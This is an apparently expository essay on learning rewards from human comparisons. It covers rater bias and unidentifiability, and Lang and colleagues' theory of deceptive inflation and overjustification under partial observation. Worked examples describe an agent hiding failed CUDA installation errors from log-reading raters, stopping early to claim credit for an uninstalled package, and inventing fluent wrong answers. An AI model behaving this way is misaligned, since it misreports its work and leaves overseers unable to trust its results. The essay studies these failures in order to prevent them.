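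People can even be easier to learn from when they have a bias that the learner knows about. In a driving simulation, a driver with one of four possible reward functions had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other cars whatever the reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. Its log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing among the four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when speed mattered a great deal, leaving the road to overtake the car in front. This difference reduced the observer's log loss to 0.690, roughly what it would get by giving the true reward a probability of one half. Chan and colleagues explain that a bias helps when it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. Random mistakes help for the same reason in the Bradley-Terry model, where their frequency shows how much better one option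 is than another.

All this evidence comes from simulated demonstrators, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it. The algebra for comparisons leads to a similar conclusion. Developers do not know λ, but if they did and could measure p, they could recover r exactly by subtracting λp from the learned reward, unless the raters had paid no attention to quality.

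### Two worlds with the same labels

λ can't be estimated from the labels alone, because different values of λ can produce the same labels. If A is better by 1, B is more plausible by 2 and λ is 0.8, plausibility misleads most raters and 65% choose B. The same share would choose B if B were actually better by 0.6 and plausibility had no effect.

If quality in the unbiased world equals r + λp from the biased world, comparisons between every pair of answers have the same odds in both worlds, so even unlimited data would not favour either. Raters with any other plausibility weight λ′ would also produce the same labels if the true reward were r + (λ − λ′)p.

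The Bradley-Terry model assumes that λ is zero, which singles out one of these worlds. The assumption may sometimes be right, because people may value a clear and assured style for its own sake. In that case, part of what makes an answer plausible belongs in the reward. But the comparisons don't support the assumption, because they would look the same if it were false.

Armstrong and Mindermann put the problem in a general form. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. This is true even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this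 as a case of David Hume's principle that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that absurd explanations are among the simplest. With a small addition, a program for the person's behaviour becomes a planner that copies that behaviour, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. A different small addition gives a person who greedily pursues a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do.

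Worse, they show that simplicity fails to distinguish someone's values from their exact opposite. If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and use a new planner that treats any reward it receives as if its sign were reversed. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the explanation is barely longer. The Bradley-Terry model has the same symmetry, since replacing r with −r and β with −β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Developers exclude the negative version by requiring β to be positive. Few people would dispute that requirement, but it too is an assumption about raters that no comparison can confirm.

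A poker hand shows how one action can fit opposite values. Alice has a full house with kings and tens, and only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice may call because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and judges from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact negatives in this hand, but each explains her call when paired with a different belief about who will win. An observer might be able to identify the right explanation by inspecting her reasoning, but only if they already knew what the parts of that reasoning represented.

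Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible account of a person's values and biases is more complex than these absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is less secure than their other results because an account can be very complicated and still be the simplest one that reproduces the behaviour. The result about negation does not depend on this conjecture.

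### Assumptions about raters and verified answers

People infer one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. For example, a developer might assume that raters judge correctly whenever they can check an answer, or that confidence has no value when the answer is false. A model of what each rater believed is another normative assumption, though it may leave some ambiguity even when correct.

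The alternative is to verify some answers independently. Suppose a developer verifies that the two answers in certain pairs are equally good, though one is more plausible by 2. If raters choose the more plausible answer 83% of the time, λ is ln(0.83 / 0.17) / 2, or about 0.8. The developer can then correct the learned gap of −0.6 between A and B by adding back 0.8 × 2, which gives the true gap of 1.

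This works only if λ is the same for answers that nobody has verified, which is doubtful because questions that a developer can verify may also be easier for raters, who may then rely less on plausibility. If λ is 0.4 on the verified pairs, the corrected gap between A and B is 0.2, which has the right sign but greatly understates A's lead. If λ is 0.2, the corrected gap is −0.2, and B stays ahead. Using verified answers still requires assuming that raters' bias is the same on checked and unchecked questions, but this is narrower than a general assumption about raters.

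### Whether it is enough to know where raters err

It would be cheaper to find out only which questions cause trouble. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, offers a proof that this is sufficient. In its model, a fraction α of questions are hard, and there are two possible worlds with different rewards on those questions. In one world, raters favour the truly better answer to a hard question with probability ½ + ε. In the other, they favour it with probability ½ − ε. A learner who doesn't know which world is real has an oracle that flags the hard questions, and takes a majority vote of the labels on them. According to the theorem, the number of queries needed to reduce the expected loss from γ, the cost of picking the wrong world, to a target η is at most

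ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

If 5% of questions are hard and ε is 0.1, about 4,600 queries would reduce the loss to a hundredth of γ.

The argument fails under the paper's own rule for labels when each question has two possible answers, as in its proposed synthetic test. Let ε be 0.1. If A is better, raters are right 60% of the time, so A receives 60% of the labels. If B is better, raters are right 40% of the time, so A still receives 60%. More queries only make the majority for A clearer in both cases. The proof treats each label as a record of whether the rater favoured the truly better answer. How often raters do so differs between the two cases, but a learner could measure this only if it already knew which answer was better.

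The learner therefore needs the direction of the error as well as its location. Gaikwad comes close to offering a way to find it in a later passage on estimating ε, which suggests checking labels on flagged questions against comparisons where someone has settled which answer is better. In the paper's model, raters are equally reliable on all hard questions, so these comparisons would only have to show whether the majority is usually right or usually wrong. With ε at 0.1, the bound used in the proof implies that about 230 comparisons would settle this with at most a 1% chance of error. If raters were usually right about some kinds of hard question and usually wrong about others, the developer would need a separate sample for each kind.

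## What is learned when raters see only part of what happened

Raters can favour the worse of two outputs because they did not see what made it worse. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

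In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues analyse how mistakes of this kind affect training. They assume that raters form beliefs about what they cannot see, then choose between outputs by the Bradley-Terry formula. The model differs from the standard account only in that raters have a partial view, but this is enough to make the learned reward measure how good behaviour looks to them.

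### From what raters see to what training rewards

Suppose an AI agent carries out a task and passes through a sequence of states s, with a true return G(s). The rater does not see s. They see an observation O(s), such as a log file, and several different sequences may produce the same log. The rater then forms a belief B, in which B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they give to s′ as the true sequence. To judge what they saw, they average the return over everything that might have happened:

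G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

The rater's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula with G_obs in place of G, so a developer who assumes that raters see everything will recover G_obs, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons. The rater's random mistakes average out, as defenders of the noise model expect, but the difference G_obs − G remains. This difference has the same role as the plausibility term λp in the earlier derivation, except that here it follows from what the rater saw and believed.

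Let J(π) be the average of G over the sequences that a policy π produces, and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. Developers want a high J, but training on the learned return raises J_obs.

The derivation holds whether the rater updates by Bayes' rule from a reasonable starting point or is badly confused about what the agent tends to do. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, separates the two parts of the model in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024). Partial observability determines which facts enter the rater's judgement, and the Bradley-Terry formula adds noise to that judgement. Emmons agrees that the exact noise formula is a generous assumption, which the paper makes to show that the problem arises even under it.

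### Two ways to look better than the best policy

A rater can err about a sequence in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error and the underestimation error as

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At most one of these is above zero for any given sequence, and E+(s) − E−(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Let E+(π) and E−(π) be their averages over the sequences that π produces. Averaging both sides then gives

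J_obs(π) = J(π) + E+(π) − E−(π)

A policy can therefore look better by being better, by making raters overestimate it more, or by making them underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues name the harmful versions of the last two, and define each by comparison with a reference policy π_ref:

- **Deceptive inflation:** E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). Raters overestimate the policy more, and it looks better.
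- **Overjustification:** E−(π) < E−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). Raters underestimate the policy less, but it is worse.

Emmons illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house but wants to play. The child may sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or the child may carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see the work being done. This is overjustification, because the detour takes time and annoys the parents.

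The paper's main theorem says that one of these failures must occur whenever training for appearances leads away from the truth. Take π\*, which is optimal for J but not for J_obs, as the reference. Let π_obs be optimal for J_obs but not for J. Then J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π\*) and J(π\*) − J(π_obs) are both positive. Adding them and regrouping gives

[J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π\*) − J(π\*)] > 0

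By the identity above, each bracket equals E+ − E− for its policy, so

[E+(π_obs) − E+(π\*)] + [E−(π\*) − E−(π_obs)] > 0

At least one of these two terms must be positive. If the first is positive, raters overestimate π_obs more than they overestimate π\*. Since π_obs also looks better than π\*, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, raters underestimate π_obs less than they underestimate π\*. Since π_obs is actually worse than π\*, this is overjustification. Both can happen together.

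The same lines also show that the evaluation error must favour π_obs over π\* by at least the true return that π_obs loses (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*). A policy whose true return is 3 below the optimum's can look best only if raters' errors raise its score by at least 3 more than they raise the optimum's.

The argument does not depend on what the agent intends. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's internal reasoning, so it covers an agent that finds misleading behaviour by trial and error and keeps it because the ratings are higher. Filan pointed out an odd consequence of using π\* as the reference. If the truly best policy happened to keep raters very well informed, a policy that gave them less information could count as deceptive by comparison. Lang and colleagues considered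 letting users of the definition choose their own reference, but Emmons said that this could change its meaning too much. A free choice of reference would probably also break the theorem, which requires the reference to be truly better than π_obs.

Overestimation alone does not measure harm. Lang and colleagues construct a case where the trained policy looks better than it is but is still the best available, and another where the policy is far from the best even though it looks worse than it is.

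### Hiding a failed installation

To illustrate deceptive inflation, Lang and colleagues describe a software agent that installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running general computations on the card. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation reduces the reward by 5. The rater reads only the log, and the agent can discard any error message by adding a few characters to the command. Hiding a failure reduces the reward by a further h, because the rater would have wanted to know about it.

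A successful CUDA installation appears in the log either way. A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − h. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability of b, this bare log looks worth

(1 − b) · 1 + b · (−4 − h) = 1 − b(5 + h)

A failure that appears in the log looks worth exactly what it is worth, −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better than showing them when 1 − b(5 + h) is greater than −4, which means

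b < 5 / (5 + h)

With h = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that a bare log conceals a failure still values it at −3.8, because there is a 20% chance of an innocent explanation. That is slightly above the −4 for a visible error message, so the rater rewards the agent for hiding errors. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, to 50% at h = 5 and 20% at h = 20.

An open attempt to install CUDA has an average return of 11q − 4(1 − q), or 15q − 4, where q is the chance that the installation succeeds. Stopping returns 1, so the agent should try only when q is above 1/3. The table shows one case on each side of that threshold, with h = 1.

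| q | b | After installing the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | stops | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | tries CUDA and logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | tries CUDA and hides errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

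In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors, but hiding the errors makes the return look higher by 1 to raters. Training therefore favors hiding them, which lowers the true return by 0.5 and raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5. This is deceptive inflation.

In the second case, the installation fails nine times in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But the rater is suspicious and judges a bare log very harshly. The policy that looks best to the rater is to attempt the installation openly, which usually leaves a failure in the log. This is overjustification, because it reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true return by 3.5.

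When q is below 1/3, no level of suspicion from the rater leads to the right policy. As long as success is possible, trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a better one. The rater's suspicion only affects which of the two wrong policies is learned.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in a small experiment. They simulated a rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible sequences, fitted a reward to them by logistic regression, and computed the best policy for that reward. With q fixed at 0.5, they varied h and b, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the predicted threshold. This confirms that ordinary reward fitting matches the algebra, but it provides no evidence about people, because the simulated rater was given the beliefs that the theory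 assumes.

### Paying to show that the work is done

A second example illustrates overjustification with a minor choice about how much output to log. The agent has installed Python and may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the installation produces a message only if it fails. The agent can instead ask for verbose output, which also records success, but the rater finds the long log a nuisance. Success is worth 5, minus a penalty v if the output is verbose, and failure is worth −1.

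A silent log could mean that NumPy is there or that the agent never tried. If the rater believes with probability t that it is there, stopping after Python looks as good as a further 5t. The verbose attempt looks worth q(5 − v) − (1 − q), so stopping looks better when

t > (q(6 − v) − 1) / 5

With q = 0.5 and v = 1, the threshold is 0.3. If the rater's trust that a silent log means success is above 0.3, the agent learns to stop early and take credit for an installation it never attempted. With less trust, the agent learns to make the verbose attempt, which is overjustification. The best policy is a quiet installation, but no rater ranks it highest, because it leaves the same log as stopping when it succeeds and an error message when it fails.

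At t = 0.9, both failures occur. By stopping early, the agent raises overestimation from 0 to 4.5 and removes the underestimation of 0.25 that raters would have applied to successful quiet installations.

The experiment matched this threshold too, except in four cases where the agent chose verbose output although the formula predicted that it would stop. Lang and colleagues do not explain the exceptions. A likely cause is that their learner gave each state a fixed reward and added these up. Fixed rewards cannot reproduce G_obs exactly in this example, because the credit for a supposed NumPy installation disappears once an error message follows.

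Overjustification can reduce true return more than deception does, even though it seems the milder failure. In the installation examples above, the overjustifying agent loses 3.5 of true return and the deceptive one loses 0.5. The theorem does not rank the two failures. Filan suggested that a developer might even welcome an agent that makes an effort to show what it is doing, and Emmons agreed that overjustification is no new danger in itself. People may accept some loss out of caution because they would rather wait for proof than trust the agent blindly.

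Agents can also give up reward to conceal or reveal things they did not cause. Lang and colleagues describe a task that sometimes starts in a bad state, which the rater cannot tell apart from a better one. The policy that looks best to the rater may give up reward to keep it unclear whether the start was bad, or to reveal an unseen start that was good.

### Answers that read alike

A language model that answers a question has no log to tamper with, and the rater can usually read every word. The theory still applies if "seeing" includes being able to judge. Lang and Forré make this extension explicit by having the rater form beliefs about features of an output, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. A rater who can see the entire proof may lack the competence to check it, and so be wrong about whether it is correct. Emmons made a similar point to Filan about chess. A program that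 searches further ahead than its opponent can compute how certain positions turn out, and that outcome is a hidden variable to the opponent, although the whole board is visible.

In question answering, a rater who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one that reads alike forms the same belief about both, so both get the same G_obs. That value is too low for the right answer and too high for the wrong one, and more comparisons will not separate the two answers.

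Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" 0. A model can correctly answer 60% of the questions. If it answers those and responds "I don't know" to the rest, its true average score is 0.6. If it instead invents fluent but wrong answers to the rest, its true average falls to 0.2.

Raters who cannot check answers, but believe that 80% of fluent ones are right, score every fluent answer at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The honest policy then appears to be worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the policy that answers everything appears to be worth 0.6, so training selects the second. Underestimating right answers lowers the average score of both policies by 0.24, so the difference comes from overestimation. Raters score each invented answer 1.6 too high, which raises the second policy's average score by 0.64. The honest policy invents no answers, so its overestimation is 0.

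Making raters more suspicious does not bring the honest policy back. If they believe that only 40% of fluent answers are right, a fluent answer scores −0.2, so never answering looks best. This also meets the definition of overjustification, since raters no longer underestimate anything and true performance has dropped from 0.6 to 0. The definition is broader than the name suggests, because it covers a model that justifies nothing and only avoids the outputs that raters undervalue.

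Lang and colleagues prove that this problem arises more generally, however raters form beliefs or turn them into choices. Suppose output c is best, b is worse but looks identical to c, and a looks different. Trying to produce c sometimes yields a instead, while trying to produce b always succeeds. If raters prefer the look that b and c share, training selects b, because trying to produce c risks producing a. If they prefer the look of a, training selects a. No consistent way of labelling makes training favour the attempt at c. In the question-answering example, the honest policy corresponds to c.

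E+ has a familiar special case that is useful in studies with people. If raters only accept or reject each answer, with acceptance and correctness scored as 1 and rejection and incorrectness as 0, the average overestimation error is the share of answers that are false positives.

### What the theorem needs

The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given sequence always produces the same observation, though different sequences may share one. If this assumption fails, the usual fitting procedure does not recover G_obs. Suppose a rater sees a gap of 4 half the time and a gap of 0 the other half, because the display varies. The win rate is the average of 98% and 50%, or 74%, and inverting σ gives a gap of about 1.05 instead of the average gap of 2.

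It also assumes unlimited comparisons, a learner flexible enough to represent G_obs, a single rater whose values and beliefs stay fixed, and training that finds the policy with the highest J_obs. Real training does not reach that policy, partly because it penalizes moving away from the starting model. But the argument from the identity to the two failures holds for any pair of policies, optimal or not. Whenever one policy looks better than another but is worse, it exhibits deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to the other.

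That step does not involve comparisons or reward models, so it applies equally to any other procedure that selects policies by how good they look. Emmons suggested this to Filan but cautioned that the mathematics needed checking, and the proof supports the suggestion. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem. Lang and colleagues cite a result showing that a more general method, inverse preference learning, converges to a policy that maximises whatever implicit reward best matches raters' judgements. If those judgements come from a partial view, that implicit reward is G_obs.

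The model is least realistic in how it represents the rater's belief. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not compute expected returns over complete sequences of states, and that in a complex environment they can only have beliefs about a few features. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to specify that belief and correct for it, but it weakens the warning less, because any raters who give the same score to things that look the same to them will cause the same difficulty.

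### When the rater knows the policy

The apparent value J_obs(π) equals the true value J(π) in the special case where the rater knows exactly which policy produced the output, knows how the environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule. The rater may still overestimate some sequences and underestimate others, but these errors cancel on average. Even a rater who saw nothing could then give the right average score by working out what the policy tends to achieve.

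*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends the point about beliefs to a person and an AI assistant who share a goal. A person who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Their beliefs can stay calibrated even when the assistant interferes with what they see, although the interference leaves them less certain. When the assistant's policy changes from round to round, the person can still be calibrated if they know the starting policy, the rule that updates it and the dynamics of the game.

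Raters of a language model in training know none of this precisely, and their beliefs affect what the model learns to do. Filan observed that training may produce an agent that overjustifies if raters think deception is likely, and one that deceives if they think it is unlikely. To be accurate, the raters' beliefs would have to match the behaviour those beliefs produce. Lang and colleagues discussed choosing the rater's belief for its effect on training. In the installation example with q = 0.5 and h = 1, any suspicion above 83% leads to the best policy. The agent then always leaves a success or an error in the log, so the bare log that would test the suspicion never appears.

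In the question-answering example, rater accuracy alone does not help. Suppose the model already answers everything, and raters correctly believe that 60% of its fluent answers are right. They score each one at 0.2, the policy's true average, so their scores are correct on average. But with the same belief, they would score the honest policy at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so training would not favor it. The honest policy would score higher only if raters knew when they were looking at its answers, because they could then trust every fluent answer and score it at 1.

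## Recovering the reward by modelling what the rater believed

The raters who approved of the simulated robot hand when it was only in front of the ball wanted it to grasp the ball and thought it had. Standard preference learning credits their approval to what the hand did, so it rewards hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose crediting the approval to what the raters believed had happened. A developer who knew the raters believed they were watching a grasp could take their approval as evidence that grasping is good, and train the hand to grasp.

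This method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula for raters' random mistakes and adds a model of what raters believe. The same labels can come from a shared mistake or a shared preference, so the developer has to get the model of beliefs from a source other than the comparisons.

### What comparisons reveal when beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues first assume that the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. They put these beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each observation the rater might see and a column for each possible sequence of states. The entry in row o and column s is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing o, so every row sums to one. If G is the list of the sequences' true returns, B·G lists the return the rater expects after each observation. When β is known, unlimited comparisons determine B·G up to a constant, and the developer must then recover G from B·G.

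This is sometimes easy. For example, say action X is worth −1 and action Y is worth 2, and raters see a blurry display that they know shows the correct action two times in three. If they start out thinking X and Y equally likely, they value a display of X at ⅔ · (−1) + ⅓ · 2 = 0 and a display of Y at 1. They therefore see a gap of 1 instead of the true gap of 3, and a developer who knows B can recover the true gap by solving two equations. This works even if nobody recorded what the display showed each time, provided the developer knows how often it errs. Without those records, Y wins 58% of comparisons at β = 1, from which standard learning would infer a gap of only 0.31. Standard learning still ranks the actions correctly because the display's errors favour neither one, and the belief model recovers the size of the gap.

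Recovering the reward is harder when two actions, X and Y, always look the same to the rater. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, the comparisons reveal only the average of their values. Adding 2 to the value of X and subtracting 2 from the value of Y would leave every comparison unchanged.

The kernel of B, written ker B, contains all such changes: those that average to zero under every belief the rater might form. Some of them may be impossible for another reason. Lang and colleagues assume that the return of a sequence is a sum of rewards for its individual states. They write Γ for the matrix that adds up these rewards, and im Γ, its image, for the set of return functions it can produce. A learner can rule out any change that no set of state rewards would produce. The changes that remain form the ambiguity,

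ker B ∩ im Γ

Lang and colleagues prove that another return function G̃ fits unlimited comparisons exactly when G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant. If G̃ and G produce the same choice probabilities, then B·G̃ and B·G have the same gaps between observations, because σ maps each gap to a different probability. B·G̃ and B·G can therefore differ only by a constant c. Since the rows of B sum to one, B leaves constants unchanged, so B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0. G̃ − G − c is therefore in ker B, and it is also in im Γ because it comes from state rewards.

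If the ambiguity contains only zero, comparisons determine the return up to a constant, just as they do when raters see everything, and training on that return leads to the right policy. But whenever two sequences always look the same, B has more columns than rows, so ker B contains nonzero elements. Recovering G then depends on whether the assumption about state rewards excludes all of them.

### The installation examples again

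That assumption is enough in the NumPy example, where a silent log may mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent stopped after Python. The developer can work out the value of stopping from three other logs, each of which has only one explanation:

stopping after Python = (Python, then a failed NumPy attempt) − (a failed NumPy attempt alone) + (doing nothing)

The subtraction isolates Python's contribution. If the rater believes with probability 0.9 that a silent log means success, and that log looks 4.5 better than stopping, then a silent success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than stopping. The ambiguity is zero here, but the calculation would fail if Python's value to the rater depended on what happened to NumPy, because the return would no longer be a sum of separate rewards.

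Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and its true reward is 11 either way. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, comparisons reveal only their average reward, 11, so rewards of 12 with messages suppressed and 10 without would fit equally well. In the earlier case, where the true values were 3.5 for the open policy and 3 for the hiding policy, these alternative rewards swap the two values. Even a learner with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may therefore train the agent to hide errors.

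Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on both tasks with a simulated rater. They used the same procedure as in their experiments with standard learning, except that when fitting the reward, they scored each log by averaging the current reward over what the rater believed might have happened. In the table, q is the chance that an installation succeeds. The rater's belief is the probability they give to a hidden failure (CUDA) or a quiet success (NumPy) when the log mentions only the first package.

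| Task | q | Rater's belief | Standard learning | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors | logs errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 | tries CUDA and logs errors | stops after the drivers | stops after the drivers |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 | stops after Python | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 | installs with verbose output | installs quietly | installs quietly |

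Standard learning missed the best policy every time, while belief-aware learning found it in three of four cases. The theory explains the two NumPy successes but not the CUDA success, where the ambiguity remained. Lang and colleagues attribute that result to luck. Ten training runs all ended with the same policy, so the luck was presumably that the fitting procedure tends to reach a suitable reward among the compatible ones.

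Raters underestimate all three correct policies, and in each case they would rate the policy from standard learning higher. A developer who compared the two methods by asking the same raters which results they preferred would therefore choose the wrong method.

Belief-aware learning can even do worse than standard learning. Suppose X and Y look the same and are both worth 0, while Z looks different and is worth 1. Standard learning values X and Y at their average, which happens to be right, and chooses Z. A belief-aware learner whose rater thinks X and Y equally likely might assign 2 to X, −2 to Y and 1 to Z. These values fit every comparison, but they lead the learner to choose X. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for methods that find safe rewards among those that fit the comparisons, or that act cautiously when several remain. A learner that avoided every outcome of uncertain value would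 choose Z here. But in the CUDA task it would also have to avoid successful installations, since comparisons don't determine the value of each kind of success.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

In practice a developer would know B only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in B causes a limited error in the inferred return:

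‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

Here ρ bounds the size of the error in B. The factor Q depends on B and Γ, and is large when recovering G from B·G magnifies small errors. Halving ρ halves the bound. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's average return, so a policy that is best under G̃ falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the bound.

This is less reassuring the less raters can see. The blurry display is right 67% of the time, and a developer who assumes 70% infers a gap of 2.5 instead of 3. If the display is right only 51% of the time, the true gap of 3 looks like 0.06 to raters. A developer who assumes 52% would then infer a gap of 1.5, and one who assumes 49% would infer −3, which reverses the order. For two-action cases like this, Lang and colleagues give a simpler form of the bound, which applies only if the developer's figure is within about 8 percentage points of the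 truth for the first display, and within half a point for the second. The method therefore needs the most accurate knowledge of raters' beliefs when raters see least, which is also when a correction would be most useful.

### From whole histories to features

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows B, and that people do not hold beliefs over whole histories. A task with 20 steps and three possible outcomes at each step has about 3.5 billion histories. Beliefs also differ between raters. Assuming that raters update by Bayes' rule would not solve this, because the developer would still have to specify what each rater, before seeing anything, expected the agent to do.

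Lang and colleagues accept these points. They suggest that developers might train a model to predict raters' beliefs, or represent only what raters expect about the features that affect an outcome's value. Lang and Forré develop the second idea.

In their account, each trajectory s has a list of feature strengths λ(s), such as how correct an answer is or how well it reads. They call the function λ the rater's ontology. The rater's values are a list of weights w, one per feature, and the true return is the weighted sum

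G(s) = w · λ(s)

The rater may be wrong about the features. After seeing an observation o, they believe the feature strengths are ε(o) and judge the observation to be worth w · ε(o). The same weights w appear in both formulas, so a rater can be mistaken about an answer while still valuing the right things. The developer must know λ and ε, and tries to infer w.

A belief is now a short list of numbers instead of a probability distribution over billions of histories. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the rater's judgements leave no ambiguity about G. This holds whenever every true list of features is a weighted sum of lists that the rater believes at some point. G(s) is then the same weighted sum of the rater's judgements. Raters can be wrong about many observations as long as their beliefs vary enough between observations.

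In one of their examples, a child named Alice scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations, and solving them gives weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Three stories would be enough if the developer knew beforehand that the weights for scariness and moral lessons were opposites.

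### Correctness and polish

Features also make it possible to separate a liking for polish from a mistaken belief that polished answers are correct. Suppose raters care about correctness, with weight w_c, and may also care about polish, with weight w_p. They compare two answers to a question too hard for them to check. They are 90% sure that the polished answer is correct, so their belief about its correctness and polish is (0.9, 1). Their belief about the plain answer is (0.5, 0). If β is 1 and the polished answer wins 69% of comparisons, the gap is 0.8 and

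0.4 w_c + w_p = 0.8

This is one equation with two unknowns. The same labels could come from raters who care only about correctness (w_c = 2, w_p = 0), raters who care only about polish (w_c = 0, w_p = 0.8), or raters who dislike correct answers (w_c = −1, w_p = 1.2).

Suppose raters also compare two plain answers to an easier question, one right and one wrong, and can check both. Their beliefs about these answers are accurate, at (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the reward gap between the answers is w_c. If the right answer wins 88% of the time, w_c is 2 and the first equation gives w_p = 0. In that case, raters preferred the polished answer on the hard question only because they thought it was more likely to be correct. If the right answer to the easy question won 73% of the time instead, w_c would be 1 and w_p would be 0.4, so raters would also value polish for its own sake.

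The extra pair does not help a learner that has no belief model. If the polished answer to the hard question is actually wrong and the plain one is right, a learner that fits the labels to these true features, (0, 1) and (1, 0), obtains w_p − w_c = 0.8. The easy pair again gives w_c = 2, so the learner infers a weight of 2.8 for polish. Training then favours polished wrong answers over plain right ones. The belief-aware learner infers from the same labels that the plain right answer is better by 2.

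Lang and Forré make a similar point about computer code. In their example, a rater overlooks a security vulnerability in one block of code, and no other block shown has one. The rater's judgements are compatible with a reward function that assigns positive reward to vulnerabilities. Adding a block whose vulnerability the rater notices is enough to identify all the reward function's weights, even though the rater still misses the vulnerability in the first block.

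In the correctness example, the result depends on the beliefs the developer assumes, though some errors matter more than others. If raters were only 70% sure that the polished answer was correct and polish had no value, the gap would be 0.4. A developer who assumed they were 90% sure would infer w_p = −0.4 and penalise polish slightly, but would still rank the plain right answer above the polished wrong one.

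An error about the easy pair can do more damage. Suppose raters were only 70% sure the right answer was correct and thought the wrong one had a 50% chance of being correct. The gap between the two answers would be 0.4 instead of 2, and a developer who believed raters could check both answers would infer w_c = 0.4 and w_p = 0.64. Polished wrong answers would again score higher.

The earlier correction based on verified answers assumed that plausibility sways raters equally on checked and unchecked questions. The feature method assumes that raters value correctness equally on easy and hard questions. The second assumption seems safer, but the feature method also requires the developer to know what raters believe about answers they cannot check.

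### Belief models that need not match the rater's

Developers do not have a complete list of the features that raters care about, so Lang and Forré also ask how far a belief model may differ from the true one. They define one model as covering another if, for any weights the second might have, the first has weights that produce the same returns and judgements. They prove that a complete model that covers the true one will recover the correct return, even if its features are different.

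A developer's model covers the true one if each of the rater's features is a weighted sum of the developer's features, with the same weights for actual and believed strengths. For example, what a rater regards as polish might be half neat formatting and half confident tone. A model that tracked correctness, formatting and tone separately would cover this rater's model, even if the developer didn't know that the rater combined formatting and tone.

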